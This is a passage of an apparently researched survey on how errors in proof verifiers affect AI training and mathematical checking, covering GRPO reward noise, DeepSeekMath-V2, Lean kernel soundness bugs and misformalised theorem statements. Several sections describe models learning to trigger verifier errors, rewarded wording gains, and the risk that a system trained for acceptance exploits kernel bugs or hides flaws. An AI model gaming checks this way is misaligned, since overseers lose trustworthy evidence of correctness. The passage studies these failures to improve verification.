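With the error rates of the earlier example (t = 90%, f = 5%), a third of the accepted proofs are wrong if 10% of all proofs are correct, but this share varies greatly with the difficulty of the problems:

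| Proofs that are correct | Accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 85% |

The chance of a false acceptance also grows with the number of attempts at one problem. If all 64 of a generator's proofs are wrong and the verifier accepts each with probability 5%, independently of the others, it accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Reducing this to 5% would require a false acceptance rate of about one in 1,250 per proof. If the errors are perfectly correlated, so that the verifier accepts either all of a problem's wrong proofs or none, the chance stays at 5%. When a developer adds judges to catch each other's mistakes, however, correlation between the judges' errors makes the additional judges less useful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a measurement in which nine leading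 models were worth only about two independent judges.

Most test sets could not confirm a rate of one in 1,250. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the Open Proof Corpus were right an estimated 90.4% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B already agrees with 87.7% of the test labels. When about one label in ten is wrong, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the model's mistake or the labeller's.

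The error rates can also change with the generator. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, which worked without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong one's. It also rejected 49% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. However, a stronger generator also writes more correct solutions, which can reduce the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. Suppose the correct share rises from 10% to 50% and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions throughout. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong then falls from 76% to 48%, even though the false acceptance rate rises from 32% to 83%.

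### Random errors

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection thousands of times and changes the generator after each round. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model writes several solutions to a problem and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. If the verifier accepts two of eight solutions, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted solutions have an advantage of +1.7 and the rejected ones −0.6. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

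An error is random, in the sense used here, if its probability depends only on whether the solution is correct. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this case. A correct solution earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so what matters is the difference J = t − f. In their simplified model, the share p of wrong solutions to a problem changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

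where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and errors only affect how fast. If J is zero, training has no direction, and if J is negative, wrong solutions take over. The researchers estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. When they added artificial errors to the verdicts on Python programming tasks, the direction of learning did reverse at J = 0.

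A verifier can therefore be good enough for training but too unreliable for selection. The verifier in the table has J = 0.85 in every row. Even where a third of the solutions it accepts are wrong, a correct solution receives 18 times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The formula also shows that no verifier can help if p is exactly 1, because the model never writes a correct solution to reinforce.

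Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can mean a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in the Python experiments reached 20.8% with perfect verdicts. With J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. Tolerance for errors also varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 72.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems when the verdicts on 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

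In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong answer keys by replacing correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes. On such a question, the verifier always rejects the right answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer, which the model is already inclined to give. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with correct references when 10% of them were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. With half the references wrong, five refinements of GRPO did no better than the original method on any of three benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, accuracy began to fall after 400 steps, while the model trained on correct references was still improving.

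### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the solution, such as its format. A model can learn to produce solutions with or without that property, so the verifier's error rate changes during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the right answer. They added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier and trained two small models for up to 500 steps. With the perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

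| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| random false acceptances or false rejections | slower, similar final level in most runs |
| rejects correct answers in one common format | slower, similar final level |
| rejects every answer written in English | much slower at first, then recovers |
| accepts answers within a certain distance of the right one | stalls at a lower level |
| accepts such answers only on one side of the right one | worse than with both sides |
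| accepts any answer containing a certain word | stalls or collapses, depending on the word |

False rejections did limited damage because rewarded solutions were still correct. Even when the verifier rejected nearly everything, the models found a way of writing correct answers that passed, and learning resumed. But if a verifier rejects every solution to some type of problem, the model cannot recover this way, because it gets no reward for those problems.

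When it tolerated near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all solutions in a group then received the same reward, which provided little training signal. In the terms used by Rad and colleagues, J started positive and shrank to zero.

The one-sided tolerance is the clearest evidence that a verifier's starting error rate cannot predict the outcome of training. It covers half the range of the two-sided tolerance, so the verifier wrongly accepts fewer answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that errors on one side steadily push the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

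Whether training stalled or collapsed depended on what else came with the rewarded feature, measured by how far solutions with that feature scored above or below average by the exact standard. Rewarding a feature that was common at the start led to a plateau if the feature went with good solutions, and to collapse if it went with bad ones, because training reinforced the flaws in those solutions along with the feature. Rare features that went with bad solutions tended to disappear. In one comparison, final accuracy was 86% with perfect verdicts, 64% with one rewarded word and below 1% with another.

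Checking some solutions exactly can help. In the stalled runs, using the exact verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough to restore learning. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models still learned to trigger the error, but in solutions that were also correct. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so only the exact checks guided training.

These errors were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi collect similar findings for verifiers that developers did not deliberately break:

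- In one run that rewarded agreement with the majority of a model's own answers, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.
- A weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that it newly counted as met during training, the share it was wrong about grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.
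- In five of ten runs on mathematics problems with a language model as judge, the trained model's performance collapsed.
- After a model had trained against a process reward model, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its solutions, so much of the gain had come from wording.

The same pattern appeared with an exact but incomplete check, when models trained to find rules for sets of trains began restating the labels. Gupta and Joshi consider it plausible that verifiers that compare a solution with a reference answer lose accuracy during training, but say this has hardly been measured. They also find that a verifier's accuracy before training is at best a rough guide to its effect on the trained model. In one study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while those with 92% or more made it better. In another, replacing a rule-based answer checker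 with a far more accurate one added only 0.8 points.

One response is to retrain the verifier as the generator changes. The mistake bounds for online learning assume that an expert supplies the correct verdict after each judgement, which would be far too expensive for a large training run.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to automate most of that expert work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes competition proofs in ordinary language and a verifier that improves alongside it. The team collected 17,503 proof problems from an online competition archive and had an earlier model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

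The generative verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score. In training, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, provided it kept to the required format. A verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons.

To close the gap, the researchers added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's analyses by whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. A second model, trained on these grades, then judged new analyses, and the verifier's reward became the product of the two:

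reward = format × agreement with the expert's score × quality of the analysis.

The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, so some of the improvement may only reflect what it tends to score highly. If the improvement is real, the verifier became better at explaining its scores.

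The generator started as a copy of the verifier and trained on the verifier's scores. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore also rewarded accurate self-assessment. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward. The remaining 24% depends on how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's and on the quality of its self-criticism. If the self-criticism is otherwise faultless, the rewards are:

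| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator therefore earns a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it, but only if the verifier detects the flaw. If the verifier scores a flawed proof highly and the generator rates that proof as perfect, the generator gets the full reward.

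As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find and the old labels less useful. The researchers replaced the experts with a procedure for labelling new proofs:

1. The verifier analyses the proof several times independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a real problem, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is thrown out.

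Repeated analysis catches flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally, but a proof with a flaw that the verifier never finds still enters the training data with a score of 1. This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't quantify the agreement or report the verifier's false acceptance or false rejection rates.

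For the hardest problems, the model acted as both generator and verifier in a long search. It first wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. Each round selected the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably critical ones. The model then wrote a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Such a search can examine more than 8,000 candidates, so even a strict test can accept a wrong proof. If each analysis independently accepts a wrong proof with probability 90%, that proof has about a 0.1% chance of passing all 64, but among 8,000 such proofs, about nine would pass.

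Mathematicians graded the best proof for each problem:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 is above the best human participant's 90. Each proof for the 20 fully solved problems had passed all 64 of its analyses. For the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier remained useful under heavy selection, but 20 proofs are too few to measure how reliable its acceptances are. Even if it accepted no wrong proofs in addition to these 20, up to 14% of its acceptances on similar problems could be wrong (at 95% confidence).

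Other results in the paper are weaker evidence because the verifier graded them. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but the final verifier scored all the proofs, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained to satisfy verifiers of this kind. The verifier also graded the proofs of problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, which the paper found improved with repeated revision.

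### Training on steps that a program can check

When a program can check the reasoning, the training signal does not depend on a learned judge. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to problems that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. It translates each problem into Lean. The model then writes three sections, one arguing that the premises prove the statement, one that they refute it, and one that they do neither. The first two can contain a Lean proof. Each section earns its own reward for reaching the right verdict, for an accepted proof, and for agreeing with the proof's result and the final answer. If the first section correctly concludes that the statement is true but its proof fails, it earns only the reward for the verdict.

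A failed proof attempt does not prove that the answer is "unknown", so rewards for the third section rely on the dataset's label. The researchers kept true and false problems only if they had a proof or refutation that Lean accepted, and filtered the test problems in the same way. The results therefore exclude true and false problems that are hard to prove or refute.

The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on 1,700 test problems from six datasets.

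| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| problems in English, no further training | 80.7% |
| problems in Lean, no further training | 90.0% |
| problems in Lean, training with random rewards | 91.9% |
| problems in Lean, training on format and final answers | 92.7% |
| the same, with separate rewards for each section | 93.7% |
| the same, with up to three repairs using Lean's error messages | 96.5% |

More than half of the total gain comes from translating the problems, before any training. Rewarding correct answers adds only 0.8 points (roughly 13 problems) to what random rewards achieve, and the section rewards add another 1.0 (roughly 16 problems). Swapping the rewards for the first two sections lowered accuracy to 72.8%, which is better evidence that the section rewards matter. The repairs happen at test time, so they improve the system's answers without training the model. When the models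 answered without writing out their reasoning, VeriLogic led the best competing method by at most 0.8 points.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks individual claims instead of whole proofs. Its method, verifiable process supervision, first trains a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format so a program can pick out each claim. In chess, the model names several candidate moves and states what each captures, how the game might continue and how likely it is to win. The program checks these claims against the rules and a chess engine's analysis. The reward combines the quality of the chosen move with the accuracy of the claims, and gives more weight to the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong most often.

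| Measure | Format training only | Then rewards for answers | Then rewards for answers and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: best move chosen | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chess: chosen move is the one the analysis rates highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Chess: average error in stated winning chances | 31.0 points | 45.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Word problems: right answer | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
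| Word problems: written calculations that are correct | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| Word problems: answer matches the reasoning | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

The chess results are for Qwen3-8B, and the word-problem results are for a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on answers alone more than doubled how often the chess model chose the best move but made its written analysis worse. After such training, a second chess model chose the move that its own analysis rated highest in only 31% of positions, down from 98%. Checking the claims removed this side effect and left the answers about as good.

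Training on answers can make a model's reasoning a worse guide to whether its answer is right, which matters for learned verifiers that read the reasoning. Rewarding correct claims does not guarantee valid derivations, because a calculation such as 3 + 4 = 7 passes even if the problem calls for multiplication. Some of the checks are also inexact, because the game engine only estimates the chances of winning and a neural network supplies the reward for the chosen move.

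DeepSeekMath-V2 can train on any proof in ordinary language, but its verifier may miss the same errors as the generator. VeriLogic gives no proof credit for a wrong Lean proof, but a bad translation can still make the model solve the wrong problem. Verifiable process supervision needs no formal proof, but it checks only the claims on its list.

### What the training runs leave confounded

Some models improve in training regardless of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the problems. Given 60% of the text of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Other researchers attribute the gains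 to details of the training method or to the strength of the model, and the question is still open. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a verifier's verdicts were good unless it is compared with the gain from random rewards. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and several central results each come from a single run.

VeriLogic does include this comparison, and it accounts for most of the gain from training on answers. DeepSeekMath-V2's expert-graded results are harder to dismiss, but they combine the effects of a stronger base model, the verifier, the second check, the renewed labels and a very large search. The paper has no run in which the verifier stayed fixed while the generator improved, so the contribution of the renewed labels is unknown. In the work on verifiable process supervision, the main measures of good reasoning closely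 resemble the rewards. Three language models serving as independent judges also preferred the reasoning in chess, though its tidy format may have partly influenced them.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that a generator and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance stagnates by any independent standard. They recommend measuring the feedback's accuracy separately from the model's ability. For a proof verifier, this would mean training the same generator once against a fixed verifier and once against a renewed one. Experts would then grade random samples of accepted and rejected proofs from the beginning and end of each run, without knowing which run a proof came from.

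## Formal and learned checking in research mathematics

AI systems wrote hundreds of research papers in mathematics in 2026, and some mathematicians asked for Lean proofs instead of reading them. One was Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. In a post reproduced on skybrian-links, he describes receiving a 12-page AI-written counterexample in July. He replied that he did not read AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a formal version. Four hours later he had 1,076 lines of Lean, translated by the model Fable. In less than five minutes, he made sure the file could not delete anything on his computer, compiled it, and confirmed that the theorem's statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

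Buzzard had to judge one statement instead of 12 pages of argument, because Lean checked the proof. This method can still go wrong if Lean's kernel has a bug, if the proof relies on an added assumption, or if the formal statement does not match what its author meant.

### What the kernel guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, the formal statement should follow from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict ways to confirm this. The strictest uses a tool called comparator:

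1. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement and a placeholder where the proof should go.
2. Someone else, or an AI system, submits a solution file. Comparator compiles it in a sandbox, so that malicious code cannot interfere with the check.
3. Comparator confirms that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use. It then runs one or more kernels on the exported proof and rejects any axiom that the challenge does not permit.

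The reference recommends this procedure for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A positive result is reliable only if Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox and comparator work properly, no bug affects all the kernels at once, and the challenge file states the intended theorem.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the conjecture in Lean, written with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

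Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). A Lean user defines a new type of object by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested, because "tree" appears inside another type, "list of trees". To process a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its building rules used, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A meaningless expression there made it possible to prove False, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

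Nanoda did check that position, but it had a different bug that left a type name unverified in another kind of expression. The disproof used a hidden expression that the old version of nanoda accepted. Nanoda's developer had fixed this bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the kernel bug on July 28. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could be exploited even when using comparator.

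In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questions the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported further mistakes in Lean's kernel, found with an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all of them. In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more ways to obtain a proof of False, which OpenAI's internal models had found:

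| Fault | Did other kernels have it? |
|---|---|
| The kernel's test for equal expressions can miss some equalities, and a faulty memory of earlier results made its answers depend on the order of the questions | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| A check treated "cannot tell" as "no" and skipped a safeguard | nanoda accepted the bogus proof too |
| A counter used in managing memory could overflow, on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory | kernels not built on Lean's own runtime software were unaffected |

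A second kernel therefore catches many of these errors but not all, much as a second language model misses some of the first one's mistakes. All three faults required a deliberately constructed input, so they are unlikely to affect a mathematician who writes an honest proof. But an AI system trained to get proofs accepted could learn to exploit them.

Software around the kernel can also have exploitable bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a low-level function that extracts part of a text. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

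Lean's developers have since added formally verified kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. By this theorem, whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False if that set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes that would make con-leche accept a contradiction, but not mistakes in its compiler. Con-ron, a translation into Rust, therefore uses a different compiler, and another proof shows that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so the guarantee still depends partly on that kernel. Con-leche is no slower than the official kernel, and executes 31% fewer instructions on Mathlib.

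### Assumptions that the proof adds

A kernel without bugs still accepts proofs from false axioms, because it checks only whether conclusions follow from the axioms. If a file declares "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom, the kernel will accept anything derived from it. The kernel also accepts the placeholder "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, because Lean turns it into an axiom.

Such gaps are easy to overlook in a large project. Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem whose proof is accepted, even if the proof uses a lemma that somebody left unproved. To find the gap, the user has to ask Lean for every axiom on which the theorem depends, directly or through other results. As Lean Language Reference explains, an ordinary proof should list at most three:

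- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- From any collection known to be non-empty, one can choose a member.
- If one groups objects by some relation, related objects become equal in the grouped version.

Some proofs also use the result of a compiled program, which can be much faster than having the kernel do the calculation. The kernel then accepts the program's result as an axiom. If the compiled program and its logical definition give different results on some input, it can be possible to prove a false statement. Comparator rejects such a proof unless the challenge permits the axiom, and external kernels cannot check the calculation because they lack access to Lean's compiler.

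### Statements that do not say what was meant

Buzzard proposed four tests for AI-written Lean code in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In the wording that Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes, they ask whether:

1. the Lean statement matches the informal one
2. the code compiles
3. the code proves the theorem as stated
4. the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel.

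Programs can do most of the work for the last three, although the second can require a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The first test requires someone to understand both statements. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A misstatement that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, since a proof of it will compile. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*,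 someone can redefine the natural numbers or their operations so that an unrelated theorem looks like Fermat's.

The difficulty of this test depends on how many definitions the statement needs. Buzzard could check the July counterexample quickly because Mathlib's maintainers had already reviewed every concept in it. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. In Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

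Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly. The theorem states that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a wrong definition removed one of these groups from the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. However, a proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. In an extreme case, a list that included "any other finite simple group" would make the theorem trivial.

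### Programs and language models as judges of a translation

When people have too many statements to compare, they can use language models to judge the translations, which brings back the errors of learned verifiers. In October 2026, Mei and Douglas (2026), in *BEYOND LLM JUDGE*, compared several methods on 1,810 pairs of informal and formal statements. Their own method combines three checks and flags a statement if any of them finds a fault:

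- In the semantic check, one language model compares the two statements directly. Another translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the comments in the code, and a judge compares the result with the original.
- The numerical check evaluates a formula at sample points, where possible, to see whether it holds.
- The vacuity check looks for theorems that are true for empty reasons. If a proof is available, it replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary statement and runs the proof again. A proof that still compiles never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

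Mei and Douglas's main measure is the accepted-error rate, the share of accepted statements that are wrong. Each table cell gives this rate, then the share of correct statements that the method flagged. The table covers three of the four datasets because the other has no labels for incorrect statements. The first of the three comes from their own project, where they developed their checks, and includes deliberately inserted errors.

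| Method | Special functions (61% wrong) | Graduate problems (30% wrong) | Undergraduate problems (56% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checks combined | 4.8% / 45% | 1.9% / 38% | 9.2% / 15% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% / 18% | 4.4% / 11% | 14.8% / 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% / 12% | 9.2% / 3% | 21.4% / 1% |
| LeanScorer, which judges each part of a statement | 10.8% / 54% | 4.0% / 31% | 12.6% / 28% |
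| FormalAlign, a model trained for the task | 42.1% / 76% | 35.3% / 63% | 80.0% / 98% |

The combined method has the lowest accepted-error rate on all three datasets, but it flags far more correct statements than GPT-5.5 alone. LeanScorer does worse than the combined method on both measures for special functions and undergraduate problems. On the graduate problems, LeanScorer flags fewer correct statements, but a larger share of the statements it accepts are wrong.

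As with proofs, the accepted-error rate depends on how much of the material is wrong. If 10% of the statements about special functions were wrong instead of 61%, GPT-5.5's rate would fall from 15.7% to 1.3% without any improvement in its judgement.

Some of the labels were also wrong. Experts reviewed the graduate problems that the combined method had flagged despite a "correct" label, and found 61 with real defects and 35 false alarms. Removing the 61 defective problems from the set labeled correct lowers the method's false rejection rate from 38% to roughly 19%. In 43 of the 61, the Lean version was faithful but the original problem was faulty.

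The claim in one such problem is that an approximation error is at most C · |z|ᵐ⁺¹, for a constant C that does not depend on z or m. The numerical check found a counterexample in which m is 1 and the error is |z|. C would then have to be at least 1/|z|, which is impossible for a fixed C as z approaches 0. Every other method in the comparison accepted the statement. The language models were right that the translation was faithful, but the original claim was false, so the translation is of little use in a mathematical library.

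The vacuity check caught a subtler mistake in a theorem about the complex zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral. The source lists these zeros in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts kept increasing. No complete list of the zeros has that property, so the assumptions contradicted each other and implied any conclusion. The Lean proof compiled, and all the language-model judges called the translation faithful.

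The two mechanical checks apply only to some statements. Sampling can miss a single bad point, and the vacuity check needs a finished proof to detect contradictory assumptions. The semantic check therefore raises most of the flags and most of the false alarms. In the unlabelled dataset, drawn from six research-level formalisation projects, it accounted for 143 of the 149 false alarms. The combined method found 205 real defects among that dataset's 617 statements.

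Proofs can accumulate faster than anyone checks that the formal statements mean what they should. Mei and Douglas are formalising a reference work on special functions with 8,833 numbered equations. They had stated 1,326 of them in Lean and proved 1,142, but only 641 had passed the checks on meaning.

### Following the written argument

A valid formal proof of a correct formal statement does not show that the accompanying written proof is correct, because the translator may have replaced a faulty step with a sound one or used a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, report such a mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The Lean proof can still establish its own formal statement, but readers cannot rely on it to confirm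 the written argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. They place the task arbitrarily high in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable problems by the number of alternating "for every" and "there is" quantifiers needed to define them. Like the undecidability of entailment, this result rules out a method that always works, but a particular translation can still be right.

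*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks students' proofs in undergraduate mathematics. Language models interpret a handwritten or typed proof, translate each step into Lean and try to prove it. The system then translates the formal steps back into ordinary language, so the student can see how it understood the proof. Such a system has to follow the student's reasoning closely, because if it silently repaired a flawed argument, the student would not learn of the flaw.

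LeanSide marked 11 of 56 correct proofs as erroneous, a false rejection rate of 20%, although with so few proofs the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 32%. Even if the kernel makes no mistake, a correct step can fail because the translation is bad or the model could not find a formal proof, as with LeanPRM's training labels.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M2F*, translated 479 pages of mathematics, mostly from textbooks, into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks. Their system first writes definitions and theorem statements, and keeps a change only if it brings the file closer to compiling without errors. This rule does not check whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence in the book. In the second stage, the statements are fixed and the system may change only the proofs, so it cannot make a proof succeed by weakening the theorem. M2F also exposed a faulty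 benchmark statement that language-model checks had missed. Trying to prove a formal statement can be a better test of it than comparing it with the original text, because a prover has to work with everything the statement implies.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. A kernel would catch a sign error in a formal proof, because the two sides of some equation would no longer match.

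A paper could come with Lean code without Lean having checked its main result. Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not even state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically applied Buzzard's four tests, although he had no reason to expect any of these papers to fail.

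The three retractions among papers without Lean code, against none among the others, are weak evidence of a difference between the two groups. If every paper had been equally likely to contain the error, the chance that all three retracted papers lacked Lean code would have been 17% (0.55³). The three cases also share the same kind of error and may not be independent, and the papers with Lean code may have been easier to formalise.

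### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, avoided most of the difficulty of judging a formal statement. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

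No person could check a 17-million-line proof by reading it, but the statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. Mathlib contains a version of this statement, and according to the Lean community, its maintainers have checked that it expresses the hypothesis correctly. A proof of that version therefore needs no new judgement about what the theorem means. The classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is also far too long to read, still requires that judgement.

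People who had no part in writing the proof could also check it repeatedly. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms the result with separate computer checks, including some on a second, shorter version of 76,000 lines. The shorter version is more than 200 times easier to store and recheck, but it does not have to be readable to be certified.

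### Why these cases give no error rate

Calculating a false acceptance rate requires knowing how many incorrect proofs the checker received, and nobody knows this number for the 722 papers. The three retractions show that at least 0.8% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code were wrong, but others may contain undiscovered errors. Likewise, the Collatz "disproof" shows that Lean's kernel could accept a false theorem, but not how often this happens. People are also more likely to report dramatic successes and failures than ordinary checks.

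Reports of AI finding mistakes in published papers can leave both the false alarm rate and the number of missed errors uncertain. Suppose a mathematician runs a language model on 36 published papers, and all five of the errors it flags prove to be real. With only five flags, up to 45% of the model's flags on similar papers could still be false alarms (at 95% confidence). The result is even less informative about missed errors, because the model found every error if the papers contain only five, but just 10% of them if the papers contain 50. To count the missed errors, experts would have to read the unflagged papers as carefully as the flagged ones.
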